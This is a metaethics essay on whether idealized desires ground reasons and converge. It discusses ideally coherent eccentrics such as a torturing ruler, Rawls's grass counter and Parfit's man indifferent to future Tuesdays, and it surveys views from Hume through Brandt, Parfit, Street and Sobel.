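# Ideally coherent eccentrics and whether idealized desires converge

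## What idealized-desire theories claim and what would count as a counterexample

An ideally coherent eccentric is an imagined person who knows every relevant fact, makes no mistakes in reasoning, has no conflicting attitudes, and still wants something terrible or bizarre. The philosopher Sharon Street named these characters in 2009, though others had invented them long before. One of the best known, named after the emperor Caligula, is a ruler whose only aim is that other people suffer. He knows exactly what the suffering is like for them. He has thought through the other lives he could lead and finds them dull. He plans well and never regrets anything.

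Most people want to say that he has no reason at all to order the next torture. But one influential family of theories holds that what a person has reason to do depends on what they would want if they were fully informed and had reflected clearly and consistently, and the ruler already meets both conditions.

### Reasons and desires

A "reason" here is a normative reason, which T. M. Scanlon described as "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* entry on justification and motivation contrasts it with a motivating reason, the reason that actually guides what someone does. The ruler's taste for screams explains his order, but that leaves open whether anything counts in favor of it. Normative reasons also vary in weight. Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*,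 gives the case of a tired father who has a reason to go straight to bed and a weightier one to tuck in his toddler first. So even if the ruler has some reason to torture, it doesn't follow that he ought to.

Desires can be ultimate or instrumental. A thirsty woman wants a drink for its own sake, but she wants to reach the drinking fountain only as a means to it. *Instrumentalism* (Fehige 2001) examines the doctrine that people can choose their means more or less rationally, but their ends are neither rational nor irrational. Eccentrics are a problem because of their ultimate desires, so a man who counts blades of grass because somebody pays him to doesn't pose one.

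Subjectivism about reasons is the view that all of an agent's reasons for acting depend on that agent's own desires or values, actual or idealized. Nearly everyone agrees that people usually have reason to get what they want. Critics of subjectivism can explain this, as Chappell does in *Parfit's Ethics*, by pointing out that getting what we want tends to make us happy and that we tend to want good things. Subjectivists hold instead that the reason depends on the desire itself. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, treats matters of taste as the area where the view is most plausible. If you like chocolate ice cream better than vanilla, you have a reason to pick the chocolate, and it is hard to see what besides your preference could give you that reason.

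Realism about reasons, also called objectivism, is the view that some facts about reasons hold regardless of what any agent values. Reitsma thinks realists should grant that other reasons can depend on what a person likes. He supports Liverpool, so he has a reason to accept free tickets to the club's stadium that his mother, who hates crowds, does not have. Subjectivists claim that every reason depends on someone's desires, so a single reason that did not would prove them wrong.

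### Why subjectivists idealize

On the simplest desire-based theory, you have a reason to do something if and only if doing it will serve some desire of yours. Bernard Williams set out this theory in *Internal and external reasons* in order to improve on it, and he gave an example of where it fails. A man who has ordered a gin and tonic is holding a glass of petrol. He reasonably believes it is gin, and he wants to drink what is in the glass. The theory implies that he has a reason to drink it, but few would say that he does. So subjectivists commonly appeal to the desires people would have if they knew the facts, rather than the desires they actually have.

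Theorists disagree about how much the idealization should include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* entry on internal and external reasons lists several proposals, including full information, the mere absence of relevant false beliefs, and "cognitive psychotherapy", Richard Brandt's term for repeatedly and vividly confronting one's desires with the facts.

David Enoch argued in 2005 that subjectivists have no good reason to idealize desires. Charging a watch's battery makes sense, he said, because there is a correct time that the watch may get wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, it could never be wrong, and charging the battery could not make it more accurate. Similarly, idealizing desires makes sense only if there is already a right answer for them to track, as realists believe. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that there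 are independent facts to get right, but they are ordinary facts about what each option would be like. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it and yet love it on the first bite. A desire formed in ignorance is a desire for the option as the person falsely imagines it, and subjectivists have their own grounds for preferring desires based on what the option is actually like.

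That seems a good answer for the information requirement, but it does less to explain why the desires must also be coherent. Sobel (2007), in *Practical Reasons and Mistakes of Practical Rationality*, admits that subjectivists have said little about what must go right besides good information.

Reitsma thinks the petrol case never called for idealizing. The man actually wants gin and the glass does not contain gin, which settles that he should leave it alone. Reitsma also repeats Donald Hubin's warning that perfect information might have freak effects. Vivid awareness of some facts about number theory could, through a quirk of physiology, leave a man wanting to put pebbles in his navel, and it would be odd to think he therefore has a reason to do so now. But the more troublesome eccentrics have their strange desires before idealization and keep them afterwards, so giving up idealization would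 not get rid of the ruler, who actually wants people to suffer.

### Procedure, substance and coherence

Standards of procedural rationality concern how one reasons and how one's attitudes fit together, not what one wants. Standards of substantive rationality rule out some ultimate desires as irrational, or require others, because of what they are desires for. A subjectivist can idealize only with procedural standards. If she added "and does not want to torture anyone" to the ideal conditions, the ruler would fail them, but her theory would then contain a judgment about what is worth wanting that did not come from any agent's desires. Sobel's rule of thumb is that a proper procedure should not directly exclude any particular thing as the object of an idealized desire. He adds that this kind of neutrality isn't enough. A theory that counted only the desires you have while wearing a hat would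 be neutral about objects but still absurd, because wearing a hat has nothing to do with what you really care about.

Coherence is the main procedural standard apart from good information. In *What is (in)coherence?*, Worsnip describes someone who intends to tell a friend about her partner's infidelity, believes that the only way to do it is to phone today, and does not intend to phone. He also describes a philosopher planning a Saturday who prefers writing to volunteering, volunteering to television, and television to writing. In both cases, each attitude is fine on its own but the combination is incoherent. Worsnip proposes, roughly, that a set of attitudes is incoherent when it is part of the nature of those attitudes that any agent who holds them all, and sees plainly that she does, will be disposed to give one up. A disposition that came only from a quirk in one person's psychology would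 not count.

The ruler looks coherent by this test, because he can consider his aims, beliefs and plans together and feel no pressure to drop any of them.

Structural and substantive standards can be hard to tell apart. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a future Tuesday. Chappell notes that a subjectivist could fault this man on structural grounds, for treating like cases differently. But if the man stopped caring about future agony on any day, he would be perfectly consistent and, in Chappell's view, worse than before. To fault him then, one has to appeal to a substantive standard, that agony is worth avoiding.

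Convergence is the claim that all agents who met the ideal conditions would end up with the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. Their tastes could still differ, since a liking for chocolate can be one of the circumstances. Michael Smith, Julia Markovits and Kantian constructivists all defend versions of this claim. Kantian constructivists hold that reasons are fixed from the agent's standpoint, but that every such standpoint entails moral requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) sets out Christine Korsgaard's argument for this view. She argues that whenever we deliberate, we treat our ends as worth pursuing, and so treat our own capacity to reason as a source of value. To be consistent, we must then value the same capacity in everyone else, so on her account a Mafioso who refuses to do this is failing as a rational agent.

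Sobel doubts that immorality must involve incoherence. He compares the idea to the suggestion that anyone who makes something ugly must have contradicted himself. Immorality seems to him mean and selfish, which is a different fault from incoherence.

### What an eccentric could refute

A theory of idealized desires can come with any of these claims attached:

- **Grounding:** an agent's idealized desires fix that agent's reasons.
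- **Convergence:** all idealized agents would agree about what to do in given circumstances.
- **Decency:** no idealized agent would want anything terrible.

Convergence and Decency are logically independent, and different eccentrics bear on different claims. John Rawls's man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass harms nobody. If that desire could survive idealization intact, his idealized desires would differ from most other people's, so Convergence would be false, but Decency could still be true. If every idealized agent wanted to torture, Convergence would be true and Decency false.

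Now put the ruler beside an idealized nurse who wants nobody to suffer. If both are possible, Convergence and Decency are false. Grounding survives. It simply delivers a reason to relieve pain in her case and a reason to inflict it in his. Many people find that verdict repugnant, but nothing in Grounding promised that the verdicts would be pleasant or that they would match. (Smith's theory is an exception. He defines normative reasons partly through the agreement of idealized agents, so if they don't agree there is nothing left for his theory to call a reason.)

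To turn the ruler into an argument against Grounding, a critic needs a further premise:

1. There could be a fully idealized agent who wants to torture for its own sake.
2. If idealized desires fix an agent's reasons, that agent has a reason to torture.
3. Nobody could have a reason to torture for its own sake.
4. So idealized desires do not fix an agent's reasons.

The pairing with the nurse required only that such agents be possible. This argument also requires a judgment about what the ruler has reason to do, which a subjectivist who accepts that the ruler is possible will reject. Arguments from eccentrics defined by a missing desire require the same kind of judgment. Parfit's best-known example of such an eccentric is a person who, even after ideal deliberation, does not care about future agony. This example counts against Grounding only if the person has a reason to avoid the agony anyway.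 Chappell thinks that is very hard to deny, and it seems a firmer starting point than most philosophical premises.

### Possible agents and actual people

For many purposes, an ideally coherent Caligula only has to be possible, not actual, to serve as a counterexample. Convergence as Kantians defend it is a claim about all possible rational agents, so one possible exception refutes it. Grounding is likewise meant to say what makes something a reason for any possible agent, so a subjectivist can't dismiss Caligula because he is unlikely to exist.

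The claim might instead concern only actual people. Someone might hold that the human beings now alive, if each were fully informed and coherent, would mostly want the same things, or that none of them would want to torture. An imaginary ruler is no evidence against such a claim, because he is not one of those human beings. Refuting it would require a real person and grounds for thinking that this person's desire would survive idealization. Such grounds are hard to find, since real people with monstrous desires usually have some false beliefs and muddled thinking as well. Conversely, even if everyone alive converged, that would not show that every possible agent must.

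Sobel uses the gap between the actual and the possible to explain why the eccentrics seem so damaging. Almost everyone we know has some sympathy for strangers and would see having to hurt them as a drawback. He suggests that we are so used to this that we conclude nobody could have a reason to do otherwise, when we have only observed that nearly everybody has similar desires. This may well explain part of the intuition, but it doesn't show that the intuition is false.

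Imagining an agent doesn't show that the agent is possible. One can imagine finding the largest prime number, even though there is none, because the imagined scene leaves out the contradiction. A sketch of a coherent torturer might leave one out too. An incomplete picture can also make an example seem weaker than it is. Sobel complains that people who dismiss the grass counter seldom keep in mind that he has a vivid and accurate sense of friendship and of more meaningful work, still prefers the grass, and never regrets it. With all of that in mind, Sobel is less sure that the man would be better off back at the cocktail party.

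### The three responses

Someone who wants to keep Grounding, Convergence and Decency together has to deny that the agent is possible. Korsgaard takes this approach to the Mafioso, arguing that his description seems coherent only until one works out what valuing anything commits a person to. This approach succeeds only if the hidden incoherence can be shown without assuming in advance that the desire is a bad one.

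Others accept the agent as rational and keep Grounding. Street does so as a Humean constructivist. She thinks that reasons follow from an agent's own values and that there are no values every agent must share. She defends even the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays. Chappell disputed this defense in a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Accepting the ruler as rational does not mean approving of him. Sobel allows that everyone morally ought to be moral, and denies only that everyone must have decisive reason to be.

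Parfit and Chappell reject the theory. They agree with Street that the agent is possible and makes no procedural mistakes, and conclude that an agent can reason flawlessly and still be wrong about what matters.

A philosopher can give different answers to different eccentrics. Sobel argues that ideal deliberation includes caring now about what one will care about later, so the person unmoved by future agony is not procedurally ideal. He leans toward accepting the grass counter, and he concedes that some possible idealized agents lack decisive reason to be moral.

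## 1739 to 1979: early examples of coherent agents with odd desires

### Why a desire cannot be false

Hume wrote in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that it is "not contrary to reason" to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. He said the same of choosing one's own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness, and of knowingly preferring one's own lesser good to one's greater good.

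Hume was attacking the common idea that reason and passion conflict, and that a good person follows reason. "Passion" was his word for desires and emotions of every kind. He thought reason could only discover what is true or false, either by comparing ideas, as in mathematics, or by learning from experience what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts. He learns from the arithmetic how much he needs, but this would not motivate him if he didn't care about paying.

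That is a point about motivation. Hume's case for the scratched finger rests on a further argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. Something conflicts with reason only if it is false, that is, only if it misrepresents how things are.
2. Passions do not represent anything.
3. So no passion conflicts with reason.

Hume defended the second premise by saying that his anger doesn't refer to any other object, just as his being over five feet tall doesn't. This seems wrong, since people are usually angry about something. But Hume could rely on the weaker premise that a desire can be about something without being true or false. Fehige repeats a standard comparison between a shopper's list, which is like a desire, and the list of a detective watching the shopper. If the basket doesn't match the detective's list, the list is mistaken, but if it doesn't match the shopper's list, the shopper needs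 to change what is in the basket.

The first premise is harder to defend. When someone has incoherent intentions, like Worsnip's friend who never means to make the phone call, his thinking has gone wrong even if he believes nothing false. Parfit also rejected this premise, because he thought some patterns of concern are irrational even when they don't rest on a false belief. His future-Tuesday case of 1984 was partly a reply to Hume.

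Hume allowed us to call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads us to choose means that won't achieve our end. Even then, he said, it is strictly speaking the judgment that is unreasonable, not the passion. Someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious will stop longing for it once he learns that it isn't.

These exceptions restrict Hume's example of the man who prefers the end of the world to a scratch on his finger. The end of the world would presumably destroy his finger too. If he wants the world to end in order to protect his finger, he has chosen a means that won't work, and Hume can fault his judgment. The example therefore requires that he know he would lose the finger and have the preference anyway.

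Hume's claim that the understanding can "neither justify nor condemn" such a passion does not commit him to saying that the man has a reason to destroy the world. Grounding would imply that the man does have one, if his preference survived idealization. Hume also did not require the passions to cohere with one another, and his man who prefers what he admits is his lesser good may not be coherent by later standards.

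Hume could also explain why the preference appalls us. Benevolence and kindness to children are passions, but they are often so calm that we mistake them for reason. In his later *Dissertation on the Passions*, he wrote that what people ordinarily call reason is a general, calm passion that takes a distant view of things. As Fehige points out, Hume also saw that desires can give us grounds for changing other desires, as when a smoker wants to stop wanting cigarettes. The man who would ruin himself for a stranger has such grounds if ruin would deprive him of other things he wants.

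### What a person would want with perfect foresight

Hume's exceptions concern beliefs about what exists and what causes what. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), asked for much more than true beliefs. He wanted to know what we mean when we call something good for a person, and he began with Thomas Hobbes's answer that each man calls good whatever he desires. One problem is that people want champagne even when they know it will disagree with them. Sidgwick thought this was because they foresee the bad effects without feeling them in advance, so the knowledge does too little to weaken the desire. Other things we desire disappoint us even without bad side effects, because they turn out to be less good than we imagined.

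So he replaced what a person actually desires with what the person would desire if they thought it attainable and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual," of what having it would be like.

This covers a single object of desire, considered apart from its consequences, but a person's good on the whole depends on the consequences too. Sidgwick thought that never regretting the results was not enough to show that a man had acted for his own good, because some ways of living change what people want. A man who could have been something better might sink into the life of a contented pig and die without ever minding. Sidgwick therefore defined a man's future good on the whole as what he would *now* desire and seek if he accurately foresaw, and fully imagined, all the consequences of all the courses of action open to him. On this definition, the man's later contentment doesn't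 settle whether the pig's life was good for him, because what counts is what he would choose with both lives in view.

But the definition counts against the pig's life only if the man would prefer the other life when he considers both. If he would still choose the pig's life, that life is his good. The definition can't exclude this result because it refers only to facts about what he would want. Sidgwick himself said that it contains no judgment of value and no "dictate of Reason".

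Sidgwick called this account admissible, but preferred another one, on which a person's good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason and he had only his own existence to consider. Sidgwick's idea of reason included much more than Hume's. He thought rational conduct involves equal regard for all the moments of one's life, and he argued in a later chapter of *Methods of Ethics* that if my happiness is desirable, anyone else's equal happiness must be equally desirable. A man who would let the world be destroyed to spare his finger a scratch violates that second principle. Sidgwick gave later subjectivists their procedure, but he was not willing to accept every desire it might produce.

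### The man who counts blades of grass

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls adapted Sidgwick's definition to whole plans of life. He proposed that a person's good depends on which plan is most rational for that person. The plan must satisfy a few principles of rational choice. For example, if you can do everything in Paris that you want to do in Rome, and something more, you should go to Paris. Among the plans that satisfy these principles, the best is the one the person would choose after careful reflection, with full knowledge of what carrying out each one would be like.

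None of this specifies what people should want. Rawls added a psychological generalization, which he called the Aristotelian Principle, to explain why most people's plans include friendship, knowledge and meaningful work. Other things equal, people enjoy using their developed abilities, and they enjoy it more when the activity is more complex. Someone who can play both chess and checkers will generally prefer chess.

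The grass counter is an exception to this principle. The only thing he enjoys is counting the blades of grass on plots with a regular shape, like a neat lawn or a square in a park. He isn't stupid, and people pay him to solve hard problems in mathematics. Rawls admitted that we would be surprised to meet such a man and would look for another explanation. Perhaps he is neurotic, acquired an aversion to people early in life, and counts grass to avoid them. But Rawls concluded that if the man really does enjoy only this, and there is no feasible way to change him, then a rational plan for him will center on counting grass, and counting grass is good for him.

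Rawls wanted to show that his definition of a person's good would still work if the Aristotelian Principle were false. His example does that, but it is a mild test of the idea that desires determine what is good for someone. The man enjoys nothing except counting blades of grass, so a hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good for people, would also think that counting them is good for him. Sobel's fully informed version of the man is harder to accept.

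Because Rawls stipulates that nobody can change the grass-counter, he also doesn't have to say whether the man should take up friendship if he could learn to enjoy it. Rawls thought that a long-term plan is generally better if it develops wider interests, including ones the person doesn't have yet. He considered the objection that people miss nothing by failing to acquire an interest, and replied first that human beings have a higher-order desire for the more inclusive life, which he derived from the Aristotelian Principle. He also replied that wider plans tend to raise the proportion of a person's aims that succeed, except where the narrower aims are already secure. The first reply doesn't have much force here because the man is an exception to the Aristotelian Principle, and neither does the second, because he has plenty of grass to count. So it isn't obvious that Rawls could have recommended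 friendship to him even if he were able to learn to enjoy it.

Rawls accepted a claim only about this man's good, which he kept separate from questions of right and wrong. Rational plans must respect principles of justice, which he derived in another way. In the same chapter he described an evil man, much like Caligula, who delights in humiliating the people under his power and wants them to know that he caused their degradation. Rawls called him evil because he loves injustice. He did not accuse him of reasoning badly or ask whether the man would keep his plan if fully informed.

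### Brandt's test for irrational desires

Richard Brandt gave the most detailed account of how facts are supposed to change desires. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) he set out cognitive psychotherapy in full. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, warns that the name is misleading, because Brandt borrowed only the parts of real therapies that confront a person with facts and logic. The procedure goes roughly as follows:

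1. Take a desire for something for its own sake, one that would persist if the person ignored the thing's likely consequences.
2. Have the person bring the relevant information to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at appropriate times.
3. Keep out other influences, such as somebody's prestige, value-laden language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced relaxation.
4. See whether the desire remains. If it would disappear, it is irrational. If it would survive, or if the procedure would produce it, it is rational.

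Nobody has to go through this in practice. What matters is what would happen to the desire if they did.

Brandt used the psychology of learning to explain how facts could dislodge a desire that doesn't depend on beliefs about consequences. People acquire many of their likes and dislikes in childhood by association, and then extend them to things that merely look similar. Suppose a terrier bites a girl and she grows up with an aversion to all dogs. If she repeatedly and vividly reminds herself how the dog in front of her differs from the terrier, the association may weaken and the aversion may fade.

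Brandt acknowledged that people learn some desires so firmly at an early age that they resist extinction by any method, and he wrote, "By my definition these qualify as rational." He meant only that these desires are not irrational, not that other people ought to have them or would be irrational to lack them. Still, this was a large concession, because Brandt wanted to replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire. A bizarre desire that survived the procedure would have the same standing as any other desire that did.

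Sennett thinks Brandt should have been more troubled by this. A man who eats compulsively although he fully understands the danger has a rational desire by Brandt's definition, and so does an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, job and friends. Facts and logic have no effect on some severely psychotic people, so all of their desires would count as rational. Sennett allows that Brandt could restrict the theory to people who function normally, but replies that many of them have a few desires that are just as unresponsive to facts and logic.

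The alcoholic is not a clear example of a coherent eccentric, since he may badly want his family back. But Sennett's examples show that a desire can survive for reasons unrelated to its merits. In Hubin's pebble case, information creates a pointless desire, whereas here it fails to remove one because the person learned the desire so deeply. Sennett suggests a third category: desires that the facts would create or strengthen are rational, those the facts would otherwise alter are irrational, and those the facts would not affect are neither. This would bring Brandt closer to Hume, who thought that the understanding could neither justify nor condemn a desire that involved no mistake.

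In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Adrian Piper distinguishes a democratic and an elite interpretation of the test. On the democratic interpretation, surviving the test makes a desire rational, whatever the reason it survives. On the elite interpretation, survival is a sign that the desire was already good in some way. Brandt's remark about firmly learned desires fits the democratic interpretation. A subjectivist could not accept the elite one, because there would then be a right answer for the test to detect, as there is for Enoch's watch.

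Brandt also worried that a test might remove too many desires. A liking for carols or love for one's mother might have begun in childhood associations too, and a sufficiently thorough treatment might dissolve them. He therefore counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that the repeated reminders would actually diminish it. Piper objects, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, that "would actually" is still a claim about a hypothetical situation, so Brandt has not distinguished desires that would actually diminish from ones that would conceivably disappear. This objection seems too quick, because what this particular treatment would do to a desire is different from what some treatment could do to it. Piper's more serious complaint is that Brandt identifies which desires are psychologically healthy but needs a further argument to show that these are the rational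 ones.

### Agreement was not yet the issue

None of these authors used a strange agent to test convergence. Hume wanted to know what can conflict with reason, and his answer doesn't depend on whether well-informed people would agree. Sidgwick's definition gives each man his own good. His argument that anyone's equal happiness is equally desirable relied on reason, not on a prediction that perfect foresight would make people's desires converge. Brandt asked which of a particular person's desires would survive his test, given that person's history of learning, so two people could pass it with opposite desires.

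Rawls welcomed such differences in people's plans of life, because nobody can develop every human talent and we enjoy what others do with theirs. He did want agreement about justice, but he sought it by imagining people who choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own social position, talents or aims. Defenders of convergence instead expect agreement to come from giving people more information.

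## 1984: Parfit's future-Tuesday indifference

Brandt would count even a strange desire as rational if it survived his test. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that surviving such a test is not enough, because a person could know all the facts, think clearly and still have an irrational desire. His best-known example is a man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays.

Parfit introduced this man while trying to refute the Self-interest Theory, which implies that it is irrational for people to do what they believe will be worse for them. He thought the theory's main rival was the Present-aim Theory, on which what people have most reason to do depends on what they want when they act. Only one of the three versions of the Present-aim Theory he described allows us to call the Tuesday man's desires irrational.

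### Three versions of the present-aim theory

On the Instrumental Theory, you have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil your present desires. Parfit used "desire" broadly, to include intentions, projects and other aims, but he counted only desires for things we want for their own sake. Suppose he wants to go to a library only to meet a beautiful librarian. If you introduce him to her, he has no unfulfilled desire left, even if he never reaches the library. Stronger desires count for more, but several weaker ones can together outweigh the strongest.

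The Deliberative Theory, a theory of idealized desires, appeals instead to what you would want, at the time of acting, after "ideal deliberation". This requires knowing the relevant facts, thinking clearly and being free from distorting influences. A fact is relevant, roughly, if knowing it would change your desires. Parfit tested the theory with Hume's example of someone who prefers the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger. If this person still has that preference after ideal deliberation, and owns a Doomsday Machine, the theory implies that it would be rational for him to switch it on.

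The Critical Theory avoids this result by disqualifying some desires. It holds that if you know the facts and are thinking clearly, you have most reason to do what would best achieve those of your desires that are not irrational. A desire can be irrational in itself, and you can be irrational for lacking a desire that rationality requires. A set of desires can also be irrational even if no single desire in it is, as when someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Parfit left open whether rationality requires us to care about morality or about other people's needs.

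Parfit thought philosophers had neglected the Critical Theory because the popular versions combine two claims. The first is that reasons depend on what people want now, or would want if they were informed and clear-headed. The second is that no desire can be intrinsically irrational or rationally required. He pointed out that one can reject the second claim and keep a qualified form of the first. But anyone who does so has given up subjectivism, because the standard that rules out irrational desires is substantive.

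Parfit used "irrational" for anything open to rational criticism, which he thought was a matter of degree, so the word need not imply madness. A wholly irrational desire gives no direct reason to act on it, though it may give an indirect one. Someone with claustrophobia may know that a small room is safe and still have a reason to leave, because he intensely dislikes being there.

### Would clear thinking remove the bad desires?

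A defender of the Deliberative Theory might reply that the owner of the Doomsday Machine could not exist, because nobody who deliberated ideally would have his preference. Parfit answered with a dilemma about the phrase "thinking clearly".

The theorist might make the reply true by definition, so that anyone who prefers the end of the world to a scratch doesn't count as thinking clearly. But to write that definition, the theorist has to decide which desires are irrational, which grants the objection by admitting that some are. Parfit made the same complaint about people who define clear thinking so that clear thinkers always want what is best for themselves. Their definition makes their claim trivial and removes the difference between the Present-aim Theory and the Self-interest Theory.

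Alternatively, the theorist might define "thinking clearly" neutrally and predict that people who did it would not have the bad desires. Parfit thought this was hard to predict, and that even a true prediction would not fully answer him. If some desires are intrinsically irrational, a complete theory of rationality should include that fact, even if clear thinkers never have those desires. Similarly, a logic textbook that did not classify some fallacy as a fallacy would be incomplete even if no careful reasoner ever committed it.

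The second half of the dilemma applies only if some desires are intrinsically irrational, which a committed subjectivist will deny. If no desires are, the theory has left nothing out. So the dilemma shows that someone who finds the doomsday preference irrational in itself can't be satisfied with the Deliberative Theory, but it doesn't show that the preference is irrational.

A theorist might also find a middle option, a procedural standard that mentions no particular desire but happens to exclude the bad ones. Sobel attempts this by suggesting that ideal deliberation includes caring now about what one will care about later. Parfit therefore needed an example of a desire that seems plainly irrational even though no fault in the person's thinking explains why.

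### Which strange desires are irrational?

Parfit proposed that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, and even more irrational to want something worth avoiding. He applied this cautiously and judged most of the odd desires he considered to be acceptable.

Parfit did not count the likes and dislikes involved in physical pleasure and pain as irrational. Some people love cold showers and others hate them. Many people can't stand the squeak of chalk but don't mind very similar squeaks, which is odd but not irrational. He also defended whims. Thomas Nagel had imagined someone who wants parsley on the moon and tries to smuggle some onto a rocket, just because he likes the idea. Parfit called this an excellent whim, though he thought wanting parsley in the sea would be a poor one.

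Parfit even defended certain Japanese couples who were said to leap off precipices at the height of their ecstasy. They want to die only because they want their lives to end at the best point, before the ecstasy decays. Other people feel an urge to jump when they stand at an edge, although they want to go on living. If they are attracted by the thought of soaring through the air, Parfit saw nothing wrong with the desire, since "We can rationally envy birds." If they have no wish to soar, the urge may be irrational. A clearer case of irrationality is an imaginary person who simply wants to be in great pain at some future time. Unlike a real masochist, he won't enjoy the pain or feel less guilty because of it, and he knows that he will desperately want it to stop.

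Parfit thought the charge of irrationality was most plausible for preferences between one pain and another. Someone who chooses the worse of two pains may have a good explanation, perhaps that he is doing penance or trying to toughen himself, but the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays has no such explanation.

### The man and his Tuesdays

The man is a hedonist who cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences. He cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. When a Tuesday arrives, he cares in the normal way, throughout the day, about what is happening to him. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday, and in general he prefers great suffering on a future Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day.

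Parfit ruled out every false belief that might explain this. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one who will suffer, and that Tuesday is just part of a conventional calendar. He has no other belief that would help to justify his indifference, which Parfit called "a bare fact".

Ideal deliberation therefore has nothing to correct in the Tuesday man, unlike in Brandt's example of the girl who fears dogs. He already has the relevant facts, and Parfit's description includes no mistaken association that they could remove.

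Parfit expected the objection that the man is too bizarre to be worth discussing, and he replied with imaginary people who are more like ordinary ones. One cares equally about everything in the next year and half as much about everything after it. He would choose three weeks of pain starting 13 months from now over two weeks of pain starting 11 months from now, because the three weeks count for only one and a half. Many real people care less about pain the further off it is, and it is harder to say whether that is irrational. But it is hard to believe that pain in week 53 could matter half as much as pain in week 52.

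Another man gives generously when a fire or flood strikes people within a mile of his home, but does not help if they live a mile and a quarter away. He does this because he really does care much less about people outside the line, not because he has adopted a policy to limit his giving. Parfit thought it irrational to care a great deal about strangers' suffering up to an arbitrary line and hardly at all beyond it. He did not think it irrational to care more about one's own community, or even to care about nobody else at all, though he found the latter deplorable.

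### Why the day of the week seems arbitrary

In each of these cases, Parfit said, the person cares less about the pain because of a property that is "purely positional" and "draws an arbitrary line", even though the pain itself is no different. The Tuesday man prefers agony to mild pain only because the agony will fall on a Tuesday, and Parfit thought this was obviously no reason to prefer it.

Podgorski (2025) points out in *Rationality and Time Bias* that whose pain it is, like the day it falls on, isn't an intrinsic quality of the pain, yet it doesn't seem irrational to care more about your own child's pain than a stranger's. So there can't be a general rule that only a pain's intrinsic qualities matter, and the criticism has to rest on arbitrariness instead. Podgorski counts a difference as arbitrary if it gives no reason to prefer one thing to the other. The argument is then that rational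 preferences don't depend on arbitrary differences, and that the day of the week is one.

The argument doesn't count against ordinary tastes. People who prefer chocolate to vanilla usually like how chocolate tastes more, and the difference between a taste you like and one you don't is not arbitrary. The Tuesday man has no such defense, since he dislikes the pain on Tuesday as much as he would on Wednesday.

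But subjectivists can resist this in several ways. Followers of Hume can deny that preferences need reasons at all. Others can say that a preference is permissible by default when there is no reason for or against it, much as an act is morally permissible when there is no moral reason for or against it. Still others can accept that rational preferences need reasons but argue that this man has one. If reasons come from desires, his desire to have his pain on Tuesdays may itself make the day of the week relevant for him. Podgorski admits that there is something odd about a preference that justifies itself, but notes that fairly familiar views about desire and well-being allow it.

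Parfit's argument therefore won't persuade someone who already thinks that reasons depend on desires, because that person can reject the claim that a pain's falling on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about it. The argument appeals to readers who find this claim more obvious than any theory that conflicts with it. Adams was one of them. In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (1989), he wrote that Parfit had persuaded him that ultimate aims can be irrational, but had given little help in finding general criteria for identifying which ones are. Discussing another part of the book, Adams asked why Parfit shouldn't need an argument for treating pain as rationally important but not, say, the smell of eucalyptus. Parfit would presumably answer that this is obviously right, which again appeals to intuition.

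If the man were incoherent, a subjectivist could condemn him without any such appeal. Coherence is a procedural standard, so the Deliberative Theory could include it and get the intuitive answer.

### A numerical model of the man's preferences

Suppose the man needs an operation that would cause 10 units of pain if he has it on Tuesday, 1 unit on Wednesday or 3 units on Thursday. On each day, he multiplies every pain by a weight for how much he cares about it, and he prefers the option with the lowest result. He gives pain on any future Tuesday a weight of zero and all other present or future pain a weight of one. Pain later on the same day counts as present.

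| Day on which he decides | Tuesday operation | Wednesday operation | Thursday operation | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 × 10 = 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 | Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday |
| Tuesday morning | 1 × 10 = 10 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 | Wednesday, Thursday, Tuesday |

Each row is consistent. The man ranks the options by a single number, so he can compare any two of them and his preferences can't be circular. Leaving out the Tuesday pain when he ranks them on Monday isn't an arithmetic mistake, because he isn't trying to add up how much pain he will feel. If you asked him for that total, he would give the right answer.

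The rows conflict because the Tuesday operation is his favorite on Monday but his last choice by Tuesday morning. He has learned nothing new about the operations in the meantime. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent. The blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* explains the usual complaint that an ideally rational person whose basic preferences stay the same shouldn't disagree with his future self about the same choice. Its author sees the appeal of this requirement but is not entirely convinced by it.

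A trader could profit from the disagreement. Suppose the man starts with the Wednesday appointment, and paying a small fee bothers him as much as 0.1 units of pain.

1. On Monday the trader offers to move the operation to Tuesday for a fee. The man compares 0.1 (no weighted pain, plus the fee) with 1, and pays.
2. On Tuesday morning the trader offers to move it back to Wednesday for another fee. The man compares 1.1 with 10, and pays again.

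He now has the Wednesday appointment he started with and has paid two fees. His pain and fees total 1.2, compared with 1 if he had refused both offers. These totals are the same under Monday's weights and Tuesday's, so on both days he prefers refusing both offers to accepting both. The trader could have charged far more, because on Tuesday morning the man would pay up to the equivalent of 9 units of pain to escape the operation he had paid for the day before.

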